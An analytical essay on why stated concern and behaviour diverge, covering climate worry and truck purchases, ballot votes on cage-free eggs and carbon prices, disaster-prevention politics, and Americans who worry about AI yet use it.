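The car market in the 2030s should give a clearer idea of how much of the American preference for trucks comes from the rules. The Department of Transportation argues that the current vehicle classes discourage carmakers from making hatchbacks, wagons and small vehicles. If so, carmakers should offer more of these once the new classes apply and the penalties have been gone for a full design cycle. If carmakers can sell wagons on equal terms and Americans still buy mostly large SUVs while fuel prices stay similar, the industry will have been right about what its customers want.

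## Are the worried people the ones buying the trucks?

All four explanations are about people who worry about the climate and buy a truck anyway. But some of the mismatch may be a composition effect, a gap in population totals that appears because the people who worry are not the ones buying the trucks.

Take 100 people, of whom 65 worry about the climate and 20 buy pickups. The other 35 don't worry, and they could easily have bought all 20 pickups themselves. Now suppose that 66 of the 100 buy something in the light-truck class. The unworried can account for at most 35 of those, so at least 31 worried people must have bought one too. In general, if a share *a* of people hold an attitude and a share *b* do something that seems to conflict with it, the share who do both is at least

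a + b − 1

or zero if that is negative. (The same arithmetic applies to people who worry about AI and people who use it.)

The answer depends a lot on how worried someone has to be to count as worried. The table gives the smallest possible overlap between worried people and truck buyers, using vehicle shares from model year 2024 and the 2026 polls.

| Who counts as worried | Pickups (14%) | All SUVs (60%) | All light trucks (66%) |
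|---|---|---|---|
| At least "somewhat" or "a fair amount" (about 65%) | 0% | 25% | 31% |
| "A great deal" (44%) | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| "Very worried" (29%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People who aren't worried could therefore have bought every pickup. They couldn't have bought every SUV if ordinary worry counts, but they could have if only people who are "very worried" count as worried. These calculations give the minimum overlap between worried people and light-truck buyers, and the true overlap is probably larger. If worry made no difference to what people bought, about 43% of all buyers would be worried people who bought a light truck.

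The minimums also assume that buyers resemble the public, which isn't quite true. *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Davis, Li and Springel, 2026) reports that 12% to 19% of new registrations go to businesses with fleets, governments and dealers. Even if the share were 19% and all those vehicles were trucks, the minimum for households would fall only from 31% to 23%. A bigger problem is that new-vehicle buyers are richer than average and probably less worried. Still, worried buyers could all have bought cars only if they made up no more than about 34% of buyers, roughly half the national figure, which seems unlikely.

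### Pickups and party

Few surveys ask people both how worried they are and what they drive, so party is a common stand-in for worry. It predicts pickup purchases well and SUV purchases less well. Republicans buy eight pickups for every one that Democrats buy, but only about twice as many SUVs, according to Strategic Vision figures in Streetsblog USA (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the gap in pickups already existed in a 2008 survey, when 15% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats drove one. Farm work doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because a Ford truck was also the most commonly registered vehicle in 238 strongly conservative urban and suburban Pennsylvania zip codes.

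Other figures are less lopsided. In a May 2024 Ipsos poll, truck owners preferred Trump to Biden by 43% to 25%, while owners of electric and hybrid vehicles preferred Biden by 48% to 25% (reported in The Washington Times, 2024). Ipsos asked owners of trucks of any age which candidate they supported, whereas Strategic Vision surveys people who have just bought a new vehicle.

Gallup's figures for people who worry "a great deal" (69% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans) allow a rough estimate of how many pickup owners are strongly worried. With eight Republicans to every Democrat, about 13% of pickup buyers would worry that much. With the Ipsos ratio, treating each candidate's supporters as members of the candidate's party, it would be about 29%. For SUVs, at two Republicans to one Democrat, it would be 27%. An equal mix of the two parties would give 38%. (These estimates leave out independents,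 and they assume that a Democrat who buys a pickup worries as much as other Democrats, which may well be false.)

Party is also an imperfect guide to people's views on climate. Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence that the planet is warming. More directly, YouGov's *US adults who drive a Chrysler, Ford, or General Motors vehicle* reports that 49% of people who drove those companies' vehicles thought humans were causing climate change, compared with 59% of people who drove Hondas, Nissans and Toyotas. Each company sells many kinds of vehicle, so we can't infer much about pickup drivers in particular, but with a gap of only ten points, the two groups' views overlap considerably.

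The composition effect therefore probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between climate worry and pickup sales. It explains less of the contradiction with sales of SUVs, which took over the market.

### What new-vehicle buyers say mattered to them

The largest study of individual buyers, *Green Light on Buying a Car* (Fujita, Yang and colleagues, 2022), analysed 842,212 responses from people who bought new vehicles between 2014 and 2016. The responses came from Strategic Vision's survey, which is also the source of the figures on towing and hauling. A few months after buying, many of these buyers rated from 1 to 5 how important various qualities had been to their choice.

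Environmental friendliness came last of 20 overall qualities, with an average score of 3.77. Safety averaged 4.54, value for money 4.51, driving performance 4.50 and the sound system 3.96. The environmental score was still well above the middle of the scale, and buyers disagreed more about the environment than about any other quality. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was 1.10 for the environment and 0.70 for safety.

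Fujita and colleagues then worked out how much weight each buyer gave to ten criteria, including the environment and fuel economy. Their method compares every pair of scores, but the algebra simplifies. Once the researchers have converted the ratings to a scale of 1 to 9,

weight on the environment = environment score ÷ sum of all ten scores

A buyer who rates every criterion equally gives each a weight of 0.1. The researchers call anything above that "high" and anything below it "low", so a buyer who rates the environment 4 out of 5 and everything else 5 lands in the low group. The weights measure priorities, and someone can worry a great deal about the climate and still put their children's safety first.

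On average, buyers of every body style gave the environment less weight than any other criterion. Pickup buyers cared most about performance, closely followed by durability, value, safety and power. SUV buyers put safety first. The main exception was battery-electric buyers, for whom the environment tied for second place behind fuel economy. Even buyers who agreed most strongly that they would pay significantly more for an environmentally friendly vehicle gave the environment only about the same weight as the other criteria.

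To see whether these priorities showed up in what people bought, the researchers compared each purchase with the other vehicles the buyer had considered. About 40% of respondents named at least one. Most had looked at the same kind of vehicle:

| Bought | First alternative was the same body style | First alternative was a four-door car | First alternative was an SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 90.1% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
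| SUV | 80.1% | 14.4% | (same) |
| Four-door car | 78.7% | (same) | 11.5% |

Most buyers apparently settled on a body style before they compared models. Buyers who named no alternative may have decided even earlier. If so, environmental concern had little chance to influence the choice between an SUV and a sedan, which affects fuel use more than the choice between two similar SUVs.

Within a body style, buyers' priorities did correlate with what they bought. SUV buyers who gave a high weight to the environment bought more efficient SUVs than other SUV buyers. Four-door car buyers who gave a high weight to the environment or fuel economy were also much more likely to choose a hybrid or plug-in, although most still bought gasoline cars.

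More often than not, SUV buyers turned down a more efficient vehicle they had considered, even if they gave the environment a high weight. Buyers of four-door cars usually chose a vehicle more efficient than the alternative they had considered, even if they gave the environment a low weight. Since the pattern was the same at every level of concern, it probably has more to do with the vehicles than with the buyers' values. Both groups were sometimes choosing between an SUV and a sedan, and the sedan would usually use less fuel.

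Fujita and colleagues conclude that there is "broad consistency" between what buyers say about the environment and what they buy. The results do point in that direction, but they don't show that the effect is large, because with this many responses even small differences are statistically significant. Greener buyers may also have been trying to save money. The importance people gave to fuel economy had a correlation of 0.56 with both the importance they gave to the environment and the importance they gave to value for money. Buyers also gave their ratings after the purchase, so someone who had just bought a hybrid had a reason to say they cared about emissions.

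Differences by income make these results harder to apply to the whole public. Buyers with higher incomes gave the environment less weight, and those with household incomes of $150,000 or more put it last by a wide margin. *Consideration of environmental factors in reflections on car purchases* (Chng, White and colleagues, 2019) also found that richer people in Britain were less likely to mention environmental factors. Richer households buy a disproportionate share of new vehicles, so a worried family that can afford only a used vehicle has to choose from what less concerned people bought a few years earlier.

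### Why similar surveys reach different verdicts

*Environmental Knowledge, Environmental Attitudes, and Vehicle Ownership and Use*, Flamm's analysis of a survey of 1,506 residents of the Sacramento area in California, found that households with pro-environmental respondents owned fewer and more efficient vehicles, drove them less and used less fuel. Pacific Standard's *In Choosing Vehicles, Americans Not Hypocritical, But Pragmatic*, an account of a later article by Flamm, reports that concerned people did not own fewer vehicles. The difference may arise because that account groups knowledge of environmental issues with concern about them, while the original analysis linked only attitudes to owning fewer vehicles. Both report that concerned households chose more efficient vehicles and used them less.

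What people owned and drove also affected their attitudes, though less strongly than the reverse. Some people may therefore worry less because they already drive a truck. Only about 40% of those who received the survey replied, and people who care about the environment may have been more willing to.

A Dutch study is the usual source for the opposite verdict. In December 2007, researchers surveyed 1,392 households that owned a car. According to van Rijnsoever (2010), in *Consumers in demand*, 66% had a positive attitude towards the environmental aspects of cars, but only 11.5% had both that attitude and a car with matching features. (The text describes the 11.5% as a share of people with a positive attitude, but the underlying table shows that it is a share of the whole sample. Among people with a positive attitude, it comes to about 17%.)

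Much of this seemingly huge gap comes from the features the researchers chose. They measured green behaviour by whether the car had tires that reduce carbon dioxide emissions, quiet tires, a particle filter, or a gauge that helps the driver save fuel. They left out the size of the car and counted fuel economy under performance. Only 13.9% of households fell into the green group, so even if all of them had held a positive attitude, at most 21% of people with that attitude could have been in that group.

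The same table also shows that people with a positive attitude were about two and a half times as likely as everyone else to have the green features (about 17% compared with 7%). At the individual level the link was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 (where 0 would mean no link). Caring about a car's performance predicted the green features better, at 0.30, probably because well-equipped cars tend to have more features of every kind. People with greener attitudes were also somewhat less likely to own cars with features such as a high top speed, leather seats and four-wheel drive. Avoiding those features may have done more for the climate than the tires did, but it wasn't counted as green behaviour.

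| Study | How it measures concern | How it measures behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujita and colleagues | Weight on the environment relative to other criteria | Fuel economy and fuel type, mostly within a body style | Broadly consistent |
| Flamm | Pro-environmental attitudes | Number of vehicles, efficiency, miles and fuel | Consistent |
| van Rijnsoever | Ratings of a car's environmental qualities | Four green features | Large gap |
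| Chng and colleagues | Belief that climate change will affect people in the UK | Naming environmental factors as important when buying a car | Consistent |

The British respondents showed the easiest kind of consistency, since they only had to pick items from a list. About half of those involved in choosing their household's car picked at least one environmental item, such as low emissions or a small engine, but fewer than 1% picked only environmental items.

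The studies also measure different things. Flamm and Fujita and colleagues mainly compare concerned people with unconcerned people, and find that the concerned choose greener vehicles. The 11.5% figure comes from comparing people's behaviour with their own stated attitudes, which few live up to. Both findings can be true of the same people. *An Investigation into Constraints to Sustainable Vehicle Ownership* describes focus groups with 36 pro-environmental residents of the Sacramento region, which Flamm had also surveyed. Work, family, where they lived and the vehicles on the market had led them to choices that mostly reflected their attitudes poorly. Some also seriously misunderstood how much harm different vehicles do. The participants may still have driven less, and in more efficient cars, than their neighbours.

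Worry seems to affect what people drive, but modestly. It leads buyers to choose a more efficient SUV more often than it leads them to give up on an SUV.

### Electric cars in Democratic counties

The effect of concern should be clearer for electric vehicles, because people associate them so closely with the climate. Davis and colleagues found that about half of the new electric vehicles registered from 2012 to 2023, including plug-in hybrids, went to the 10% of counties that voted most heavily Democratic. Those counties have large populations, but they took only 30% of new vehicles of all kinds. Electric vehicles' share of the market was therefore more than twice as high there as in the rest of the country.

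The concentration changed little as the market grew. The top tenth of counties accounted for 48% of new electric vehicles in 2012, 57% in 2015 and 45% in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, those counties accounted for 47% of electric cars and 44% of electric SUVs, but only 33% of electric trucks. Electric pickups may appeal to people who don't want a small electric hatchback, although trucks were only about 2% of the electric market. Trucks of all kinds are also more popular in Republican counties, so the Democratic counties' 33% of electric trucks could still be more than their share of all trucks.

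Democratic counties tend to be richer and more urban, with higher gasoline prices. When Davis and colleagues controlled for income and population density and compared counties within the same state and year, a county that was 20 points more Democratic had an electric share about half a percentage point higher. That is large compared with the average county share of 0.84%. The estimate roughly halved when they also controlled for education, charging stations and other factors. They describe all of these results as associations and don't claim that politics causes the difference.

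They also don't show that Democrats are the ones buying the electric cars. Imagine two counties with 1,000 car buyers each. The first is 80% Democratic and has plenty of chargers, and 10% of buyers in each party choose an electric car. The second is 20% Democratic and has few chargers, and 2% of buyers in each party choose one. The Democratic county ends up with five times as many electric cars, even though party makes no difference within either county. Across both counties, Democrats would be only about 2.3 times as likely as Republicans to buy one.

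Larger areas can make a link look stronger still. In 2023, the correlation between Democratic votes and the electric share was 0.40 across counties but 0.62 across states, based on the same registrations. *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (2017) found that a city with more sedans than pickups on its streets had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic, and one with more pickups had an 82% chance of having voted Republican. These figures are for whole cities, so they don't show how any particular pickup owner voted.

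Surveys of individuals find a clear partisan difference in interest in electric vehicles, but not in ownership. Democrats were about 14 to 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to report strong interest in buying one, according to *Do Determinants of EV Purchase Intent vary across the Spectrum?* (2025). EPIC's *Few Americans own an electric vehicle* found similar rates of ownership in the two parties. That is hard to reconcile with the county data, but the survey included only about 220 owners, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Ignorance doesn't seem to be holding Republicans back, since Democrats and Republicans were equally good at picking out the electric vehicles when Davis and colleagues showed 997 people pictures of popular models.

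### Judging concern by a single act

Buying an electric car is also an imperfect measure of concern about the climate. In a survey that Davis and colleagues cite, only 44% of 156 people who had bought one ranked cutting carbon emissions among their top two reasons. They also cite evidence that Tesla registrations in Democratic counties began to decline in October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter. A sudden drop in concern about the climate is an unlikely explanation for that decline.

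Disaster preparation is an even more misleading sign of concern about climate change. *The Preparedness Paradox in Climate Attitudes* (2025) reports on three surveys with about 4,600 respondents in total. Democrats express more concern about climate change, but Republicans were more likely to say they had prepared for environmental emergencies. One proposed explanation is that emergency preparedness is part of conservative culture, whether or not people link the emergency to the climate. Income may also matter, since some preparations cost money.

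Judged only by how much they prepare, Republicans would seem more worried about climate change than Democrats, but judged only by pickup ownership, they would seem less worried. A Republican who owns a generator may be thinking about the last hurricane and not about carbon dioxide, while a Democrat may not have one because they rent an apartment.

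## Do people vote for what they do not buy?

How people vote may reveal more about what they want done about the climate than whether they buy a truck or a generator, because a law binds everyone. On the collective action account, a person can reasonably buy a pickup and vote for a rule against pickups while holding the same values. The philosopher Mark Sagoff went further in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), arguing that people apply different standards to the two decisions, considering what is good for themselves as consumers and what rules society should have as citizens. If Sagoff is right, we can infer little about political will from what people buy.

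Sagoff illustrated the idea with a class of students, as Keat (1994) recounts in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*. Disney had proposed a ski resort in a near-wilderness part of Sequoia National Park in California. Many students said enthusiastically that they would visit it, but when Sagoff asked whether it should be built, almost all said no.

Sagoff notes in *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* that many economists think of pollution as a cost that prices leave out, and would correct the prices to include it. To value a clean river, they may ask people how much they would pay to keep it clean, but many people refuse to name a sum. Sagoff thinks the refusal makes sense because these people are stating a belief about what is right, which has to be supported with reasons rather than priced. Similarly, a court should not decide a case by adding up how strongly the jurors want each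 verdict before they have heard the evidence.

Keat agrees with much of this but objects that citizens value consumption too. If Sagoff had asked the students to consider how much other people would enjoy the resort, they would have faced the conflict as citizens. Likewise, a vote against a climate measure isn't necessarily selfish, because someone can oppose a fuel tax out of concern for neighbours who struggle to afford fuel.

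### Eggs

The best-studied example is a 2008 California ballot measure to ban small cages for egg-laying hens, which 63% of voters approved. At the time, 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* The vote–buy gap is the difference between the share of people who vote for a rule and the share who already buy what it would require. In this case, it was 53 to 58 percentage points.

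Shoppers could have avoided caged eggs quite cheaply. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate from supermarket data that cage-free eggs cost $1 (56%) more per dozen. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, according to industry figures in NC State (2022), so switching would have cost them around $25 a year. NC State also cites retail scanner data in which cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the state's consumption.

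Voters do not seem to have regretted the 2008 result. Egg prices rose after the ban took effect in 2015, yet in 2018 about 63% of voters approved a stricter measure that also covered the sale of eggs from caged hens.

Some of the gap could still be a composition effect. Vegans can vote for a ban without ever buying eggs, and large families tend to buy more eggs per voter. To rule this out, researchers need to know how each person voted and what eggs they bought.

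*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) recorded both purchases and votes, using real food and real money. Participants first chose among a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of roughly five or fifty, on whether to ban the conventional cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options. In the control condition, about 80% of the people who had chosen the conventional cookie voted to ban it.

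The researchers varied the information and the group size to test several explanations. The results below draw on the account by Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and shoppers are different people | No gap within individuals | About 80% of caged-egg buyers voted for the ban |
| Shoppers don't realise what they are buying | Clear information closes the gap | Some support, but a gap of 15 to 20 points remained |
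| A ban helps more animals than one purchase does | Larger gap in larger groups | Larger gap in smaller groups |
| One vote rarely decides the result, so people vote to express their values | Larger gap in larger groups | Larger gap in smaller groups |

The last result is the most surprising, because the obvious suspicion is that people vote for a ban only because their own vote is unlikely to matter. If everyone else in the group is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the outcome about 38% of the time in a group of five and about 11% in a group of 51. People in the small groups had a real chance of losing the cheaper cookie through their own vote, and they were still willing to ban it.

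The experiment is a weaker test of the collective action account. Even a group of five multiplies the effect of a single purchase by five, and so many people already voted for the ban that support had little room to rise in the larger groups. Giving up a cookie is also a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a pickup.

After ruling out other explanations, Paul and colleagues suggest that people may simply have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, which is close to Sagoff's view. Lusk admits that they still lack a good explanation for the gap. The ban also led some of the voters to stop buying. Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing afterwards.

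### Carbon prices on the ballot

If people vote for climate policy as readily as Californians voted for cage-free eggs, carbon taxes should pass easily. The record is mixed.

| Vote | What was at stake | Share on the climate side |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2016 | A carbon tax, offset by cuts in other taxes | 40.8% |
| Washington State, 2018 | A carbon fee to fund green projects | 43.4% |
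| Switzerland, 2021 | Higher charges on heating fuel, petrol and flights | 48.4% |
| Switzerland, 2023 | Net-zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies and no new taxes | 59.1% |
| Washington State, 2024 | Keeping or repealing an existing carbon market | 62% |

The first two Washington measures both set a starting price of $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Yoram Bauman, an economist, led the 2016 campaign and hoped to win over moderates and conservatives by returning the money, mainly through a cut in the state sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%. A progressive coalition wrote the 2018 version, which would have spent 70% of the revenue on clean air and energy, 25% on water and forests, and 5% on communities.

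*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) compares these results with opinion polls. In a 2018 national survey, 68% of Americans supported requiring fossil-fuel companies to pay a carbon tax. To find out why support was so much higher in the polls than in the vote, the researchers surveyed about 3,000 people nationwide just before the 2018 election. Washington residents were 20 percentage points less likely to support the carbon fee than people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds.

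Washington residents gave much the same answers as similar people in other states on eleven other questions, including Arctic drilling and the Keystone XL pipeline. This suggests that the 20-point drop does not reflect weaker support for environmental policy in general, and Anderson and colleagues attribute it to the experience of two real campaigns. Only Washington had been through such campaigns, so their effect can't be distinguished in the data from anything else unusual about the state's attitude to carbon taxes. Still, when the researchers repeated the analysis for the other 49 states, none showed a comparable drop.

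They suggest a few ways in which a campaign could have this effect. Supporters wrote the ballot language, which described a "fee", and opponents then told voters it was a $2.3 billion energy tax. People may also fall back on the status quo when a decision becomes real. Opponents of the 2018 measure outspent supporters by $31.6 million to $16.4 million. But spending can't be the full explanation, because supporters had the larger budget in 2016 and did worse.

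The study also bears on whether people vote as consumers or as citizens. Ideology, which the researchers measured by how each precinct voted on other issues, explained 91% of the variation in support between precincts. That fits Sagoff's view that people vote on their idea of a good society. But the tax would have cost an average of $266 per person a year, and precincts with more car commuters and bigger homes were less supportive. Because the cost was similar everywhere, it explained little of the difference between precincts, though it could still lower support in all of them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the cost was enough to change the result in the average precinct, so most people apparently voted partly as consumers.

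Washington is fairly liberal, so the prospects elsewhere look poor. In the 2019 version of their paper, Anderson and colleagues forecast that Vermont would pass the green-spending measure with 50.2% of the vote. In a 2022 revision, they forecast that no other state would pass either measure.

Washington's legislature created a carbon market in 2021, although voters had twice rejected a carbon price. Since 2023, large polluters in the state have had to obtain permits for their emissions, and many pass the cost on to drivers and households. In November 2024, voters considered an initiative to repeal the market and prevent the state from creating another. A permit then cost about $30 per tonne, double the starting price in the proposals voters had rejected, and supporters of repeal campaigned on the price of gasoline. About 62% voted to keep the market. Kamala Harris won 57% of the state's presidential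 vote on the same day, so some people who didn't vote for her almost certainly voted to keep the market.

Rising concern about the climate is unlikely to explain a change of 19 points in six years. A more likely reason is that the market was now the status quo and repeal was the risky option, since it would have cut off money that the state was already spending on transport and clean energy. The market's defenders also had more money than its opponents this time.

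The two Swiss votes differed in what they asked people to pay. The 2021 law would have added up to 12 centimes to the price of a litre of petrol, raised the maximum levy on heating fuel and taxed plane tickets. It lost narrowly, although an early poll had put support at about 60%. The law that passed in 2023 set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and offered 3.2 billion francs in subsidies for new heating systems and cleaner industry. The subsidies came from general taxation, so the Swiss were still going to pay, but no one would see the charge at a petrol station. (Other things had changed as well. Two farming initiatives on the 2021 ballot brought out rural voters, and by 2023 the war in Ukraine had made imported fuel less attractive.)

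These votes only partly fit the collective action account. Large minorities, and sometimes majorities, support binding rules that go well beyond what they do as shoppers. But when the cost is new and easy to see, many people who tell pollsters they favour such rules vote against them.

### Taxing companies and taxing yourself

Poll respondents show a similar aversion to visible costs. In EPIC's polls, the share who backed even a $1 monthly fee on their own energy use fell from 52% in 2021 to 38% in 2025, yet 56% in 2025 supported taxing companies for the carbon they emit. The gap was wider in 2026, when 62% supported taxing companies.

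The two policies are economically more alike than they sound. An oil company that pays a carbon tax will recover much of it by charging more for gasoline. Some respondents may not realise this, or may believe that companies would absorb the cost. Others may think that companies ought to pay. In 2025, 62% assigned oil and gas companies a great deal or a lot of responsibility for dealing with climate change. The company question also included no price, which makes it easier to say yes.

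Washington's 2018 measure was a tax of this kind, on refineries, utilities and other large emitters, and it lost after opponents explained who would end up paying. If a campaign lowered support for a company tax by 20 points, support would fall from the current 62% to 42%, about the share of the vote the Washington measure received.

The most optimistic figures on willingness to pay come from *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk. They used a survey that asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes and another 6% said they would give less. In the United States, 48% said they would give 1%.

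For the median American household, 1% of income is about $70 a month, yet only 18% of respondents in EPIC's 2025 poll supported a fee of $75 a month. The surveys are a few years apart, and 1% of income is a smaller sum for poorer households, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Andre and colleagues asked about a personal contribution to a cause, without naming a dollar amount or a law that would collect it, while EPIC described an energy bill. The 69% therefore does not show how many people would vote for such a tax.

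Respondents also guessed how many people in their own country would give 1%. The average guess was 43%, which is 26 points too low. Andre and colleagues regard this pessimism as an obstacle in its own right, because people are more willing to contribute when they think others will. If people underestimate each other's willingness to contribute, a policy that most of them would accept can look hopeless.

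Fewer than 69% of people would probably actually contribute, because survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. People who guessed 43% may have been predicting what their neighbours would do, in which case their guess could be more accurate than the survey result. Even so, a politician who assumes that hardly anyone would pay is underestimating support by either figure.

### Do voters reward prevention?

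Elected politicians pass most laws without a ballot measure, and voters then judge those politicians on everything at once. Disaster policy is one way to test whether voters reward politicians who act before harm occurs.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties. They asked whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, or on preparation such as flood control, in the three years before the election. In simplified form, they estimated

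V = c + t + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀

where V is the share of the vote for the president's party and V₀ is its share in the previous election. D is disaster damage, R is relief spending and P is spending on preparation, each measured per person on a logarithmic scale. The terms c and t remove fixed differences between counties and national swings in a given year. The method therefore compares each county with itself over time.

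Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparation, by contrast, had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a reward at most about a sixth as large as the one for relief.

Yet preparation was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

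The title of the paper suggests short-sighted voters, but the details point elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra found similar effects whether they counted spending over three years or only in the year before the election, and doubt that short-sightedness explains the pattern. What mattered was who got the money. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and did not reward relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is consumer behaviour at the ballot box, and it counts against any neat division in which people shop for themselves and vote for the public. (Counties that had backed the president also received more relief. The researchers controlled for past votes, but other favours may have gone to the same places.)

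Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that election results are a poor guide to what voters want. In 2021 they asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first. After a reminder that more spending might mean higher taxes, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. People who read arguments for the other side changed their views only a little.

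Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, so Gilens and colleagues also checked real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures. For the one measure with polling available, the poll closely matched the vote. The evidence on candidates is weaker. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes the referendums as proof that Americans vote for candidates who prioritise prevention, but the referendums were votes on measures. The finding about candidates comes from survey questions about imaginary governors whose records on disasters respondents had just read.

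In a real election, few voters would know those records. Voters notice relief because the disaster is already in the news, but a finished levee gets little attention and the flood it prevents gets none. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Legislators typically think that people care more about relief than preparation, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee.

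### Why popular policies may not become law

The two disaster studies are compatible because support for a policy differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among those that decide a person's vote or action. In a ballot measure, people vote on one policy alone, so the vote of someone who cares about it only slightly counts as much as any other. In an election for office, stronger preferences about prices, immigration or party usually outweigh a slight one.

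Suppose a legislator with 1,000 voters is considering a stricter fuel-economy rule, which 650 of them support and 200 oppose, while the rest don't mind. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, backing the rule gains 13 votes and loses 20. The legislator does better by opposing the rule, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than three to one. The opponents might be truck dealers or autoworkers, whose income depends on the outcome, while most supporters would have little at stake.

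Polls that ask about issues one at a time are a poor measure of priorities, because people can call any number of issues important. About half of Americans told EPIC in 2026 that climate policy was very or extremely important to them, about the same share as for immigration and foreign policy. But when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, usually only a few percent mention the environment or the climate. The public can therefore worry about climate change for years without getting a law that most people would accept, and the same could happen with AI.

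Low salience can also make action easier, because it leaves politicians free to respond when an organised group pushes them. Washington's legislators passed their carbon market three years after voters had rejected a carbon fee by 13 points. They could do this without voters demanding it, as long as voters tolerated it, and in 2024 most voted to keep it.

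## What people who worry about AI do about it

Americans are now about as likely to worry about AI as about climate change. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

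Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but the gap is much smaller than the one Gallup found on climate change. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

### Most worried people use AI

Use of AI is widespread too, though estimates vary. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents to a May 2026 Elon University survey had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the past week.

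Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) has the most useful figures for comparing worry with use, because they come from a single survey. In December 2025, 70% of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% said they used it. By the arithmetic for worried truck buyers (a + b − 1), at least 47% of Americans were both concerned about AI and using it, which is at least two thirds of those who were concerned.

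| Survey | Worry | Use | Minimum who do both | Minimum share of the worried who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Concerned about growing AI use (70%) | Any use (77%) | 47% | 67% |
| Navigator Research | Concerned about growing AI use (70%) | At least weekly (49%) | 19% | 27% |
| Rainie and Anderson | AI will weaken human bonds at least somewhat (69%) | Past week (65%) | 34% | 49% |
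| Rainie and Anderson | AI will weaken human bonds a lot (33%) | Past week (65%) | 0% | 0% |

Tens of millions of people worry about AI and use it anyway. A composition effect can't explain that overlap, although it could explain every pickup sold in the United States. The overlap is established only for ordinary worry. In the last row, the people who most fear for human relationships could all be among those who hadn't used a chatbot that week, although that is unlikely.

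Age differences are also evidence against a composition effect. According to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), young adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves, and AP-NORC has found that they are also the most likely to adopt it.

Some users also have misgivings about their own use. In the Elon University survey, 51% of users at least sometimes felt that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated.

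### What their use reveals

Although 77% of Americans used AI, only 54% told Navigator that they were comfortable using it, so at least three in ten users didn't describe themselves as comfortable. This conflicts with Marc Andreessen's argument about revealed preferences, which implies that people who use AI approve of it. If that were true, nearly all users should at least be comfortable with it.

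Most people also pay little or nothing for AI, so their use reveals less than a vehicle purchase does. Only 3.3% of the Microsoft 365 and Office 365 users who try the company's Copilot Chat pay for it, according to a news report cited in The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). (The network opposes much of what the industry does, and its digest collects bad news about it.)

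People often use AI for ordinary things. Free medical advice, for example, is useful to people without insurance, whatever they think of the companies that provide it. An uninsured woman in North Carolina told a Navigator focus group that she sends ChatGPT pictures of her freckles and asks it whether she should see a doctor about her symptoms. Her alternative is to call her mother, who tells her to look it up online. An uninsured man in Arizona sometimes asks ChatGPT for more detail about home remedies for his mother and his partner, who both have diabetes.

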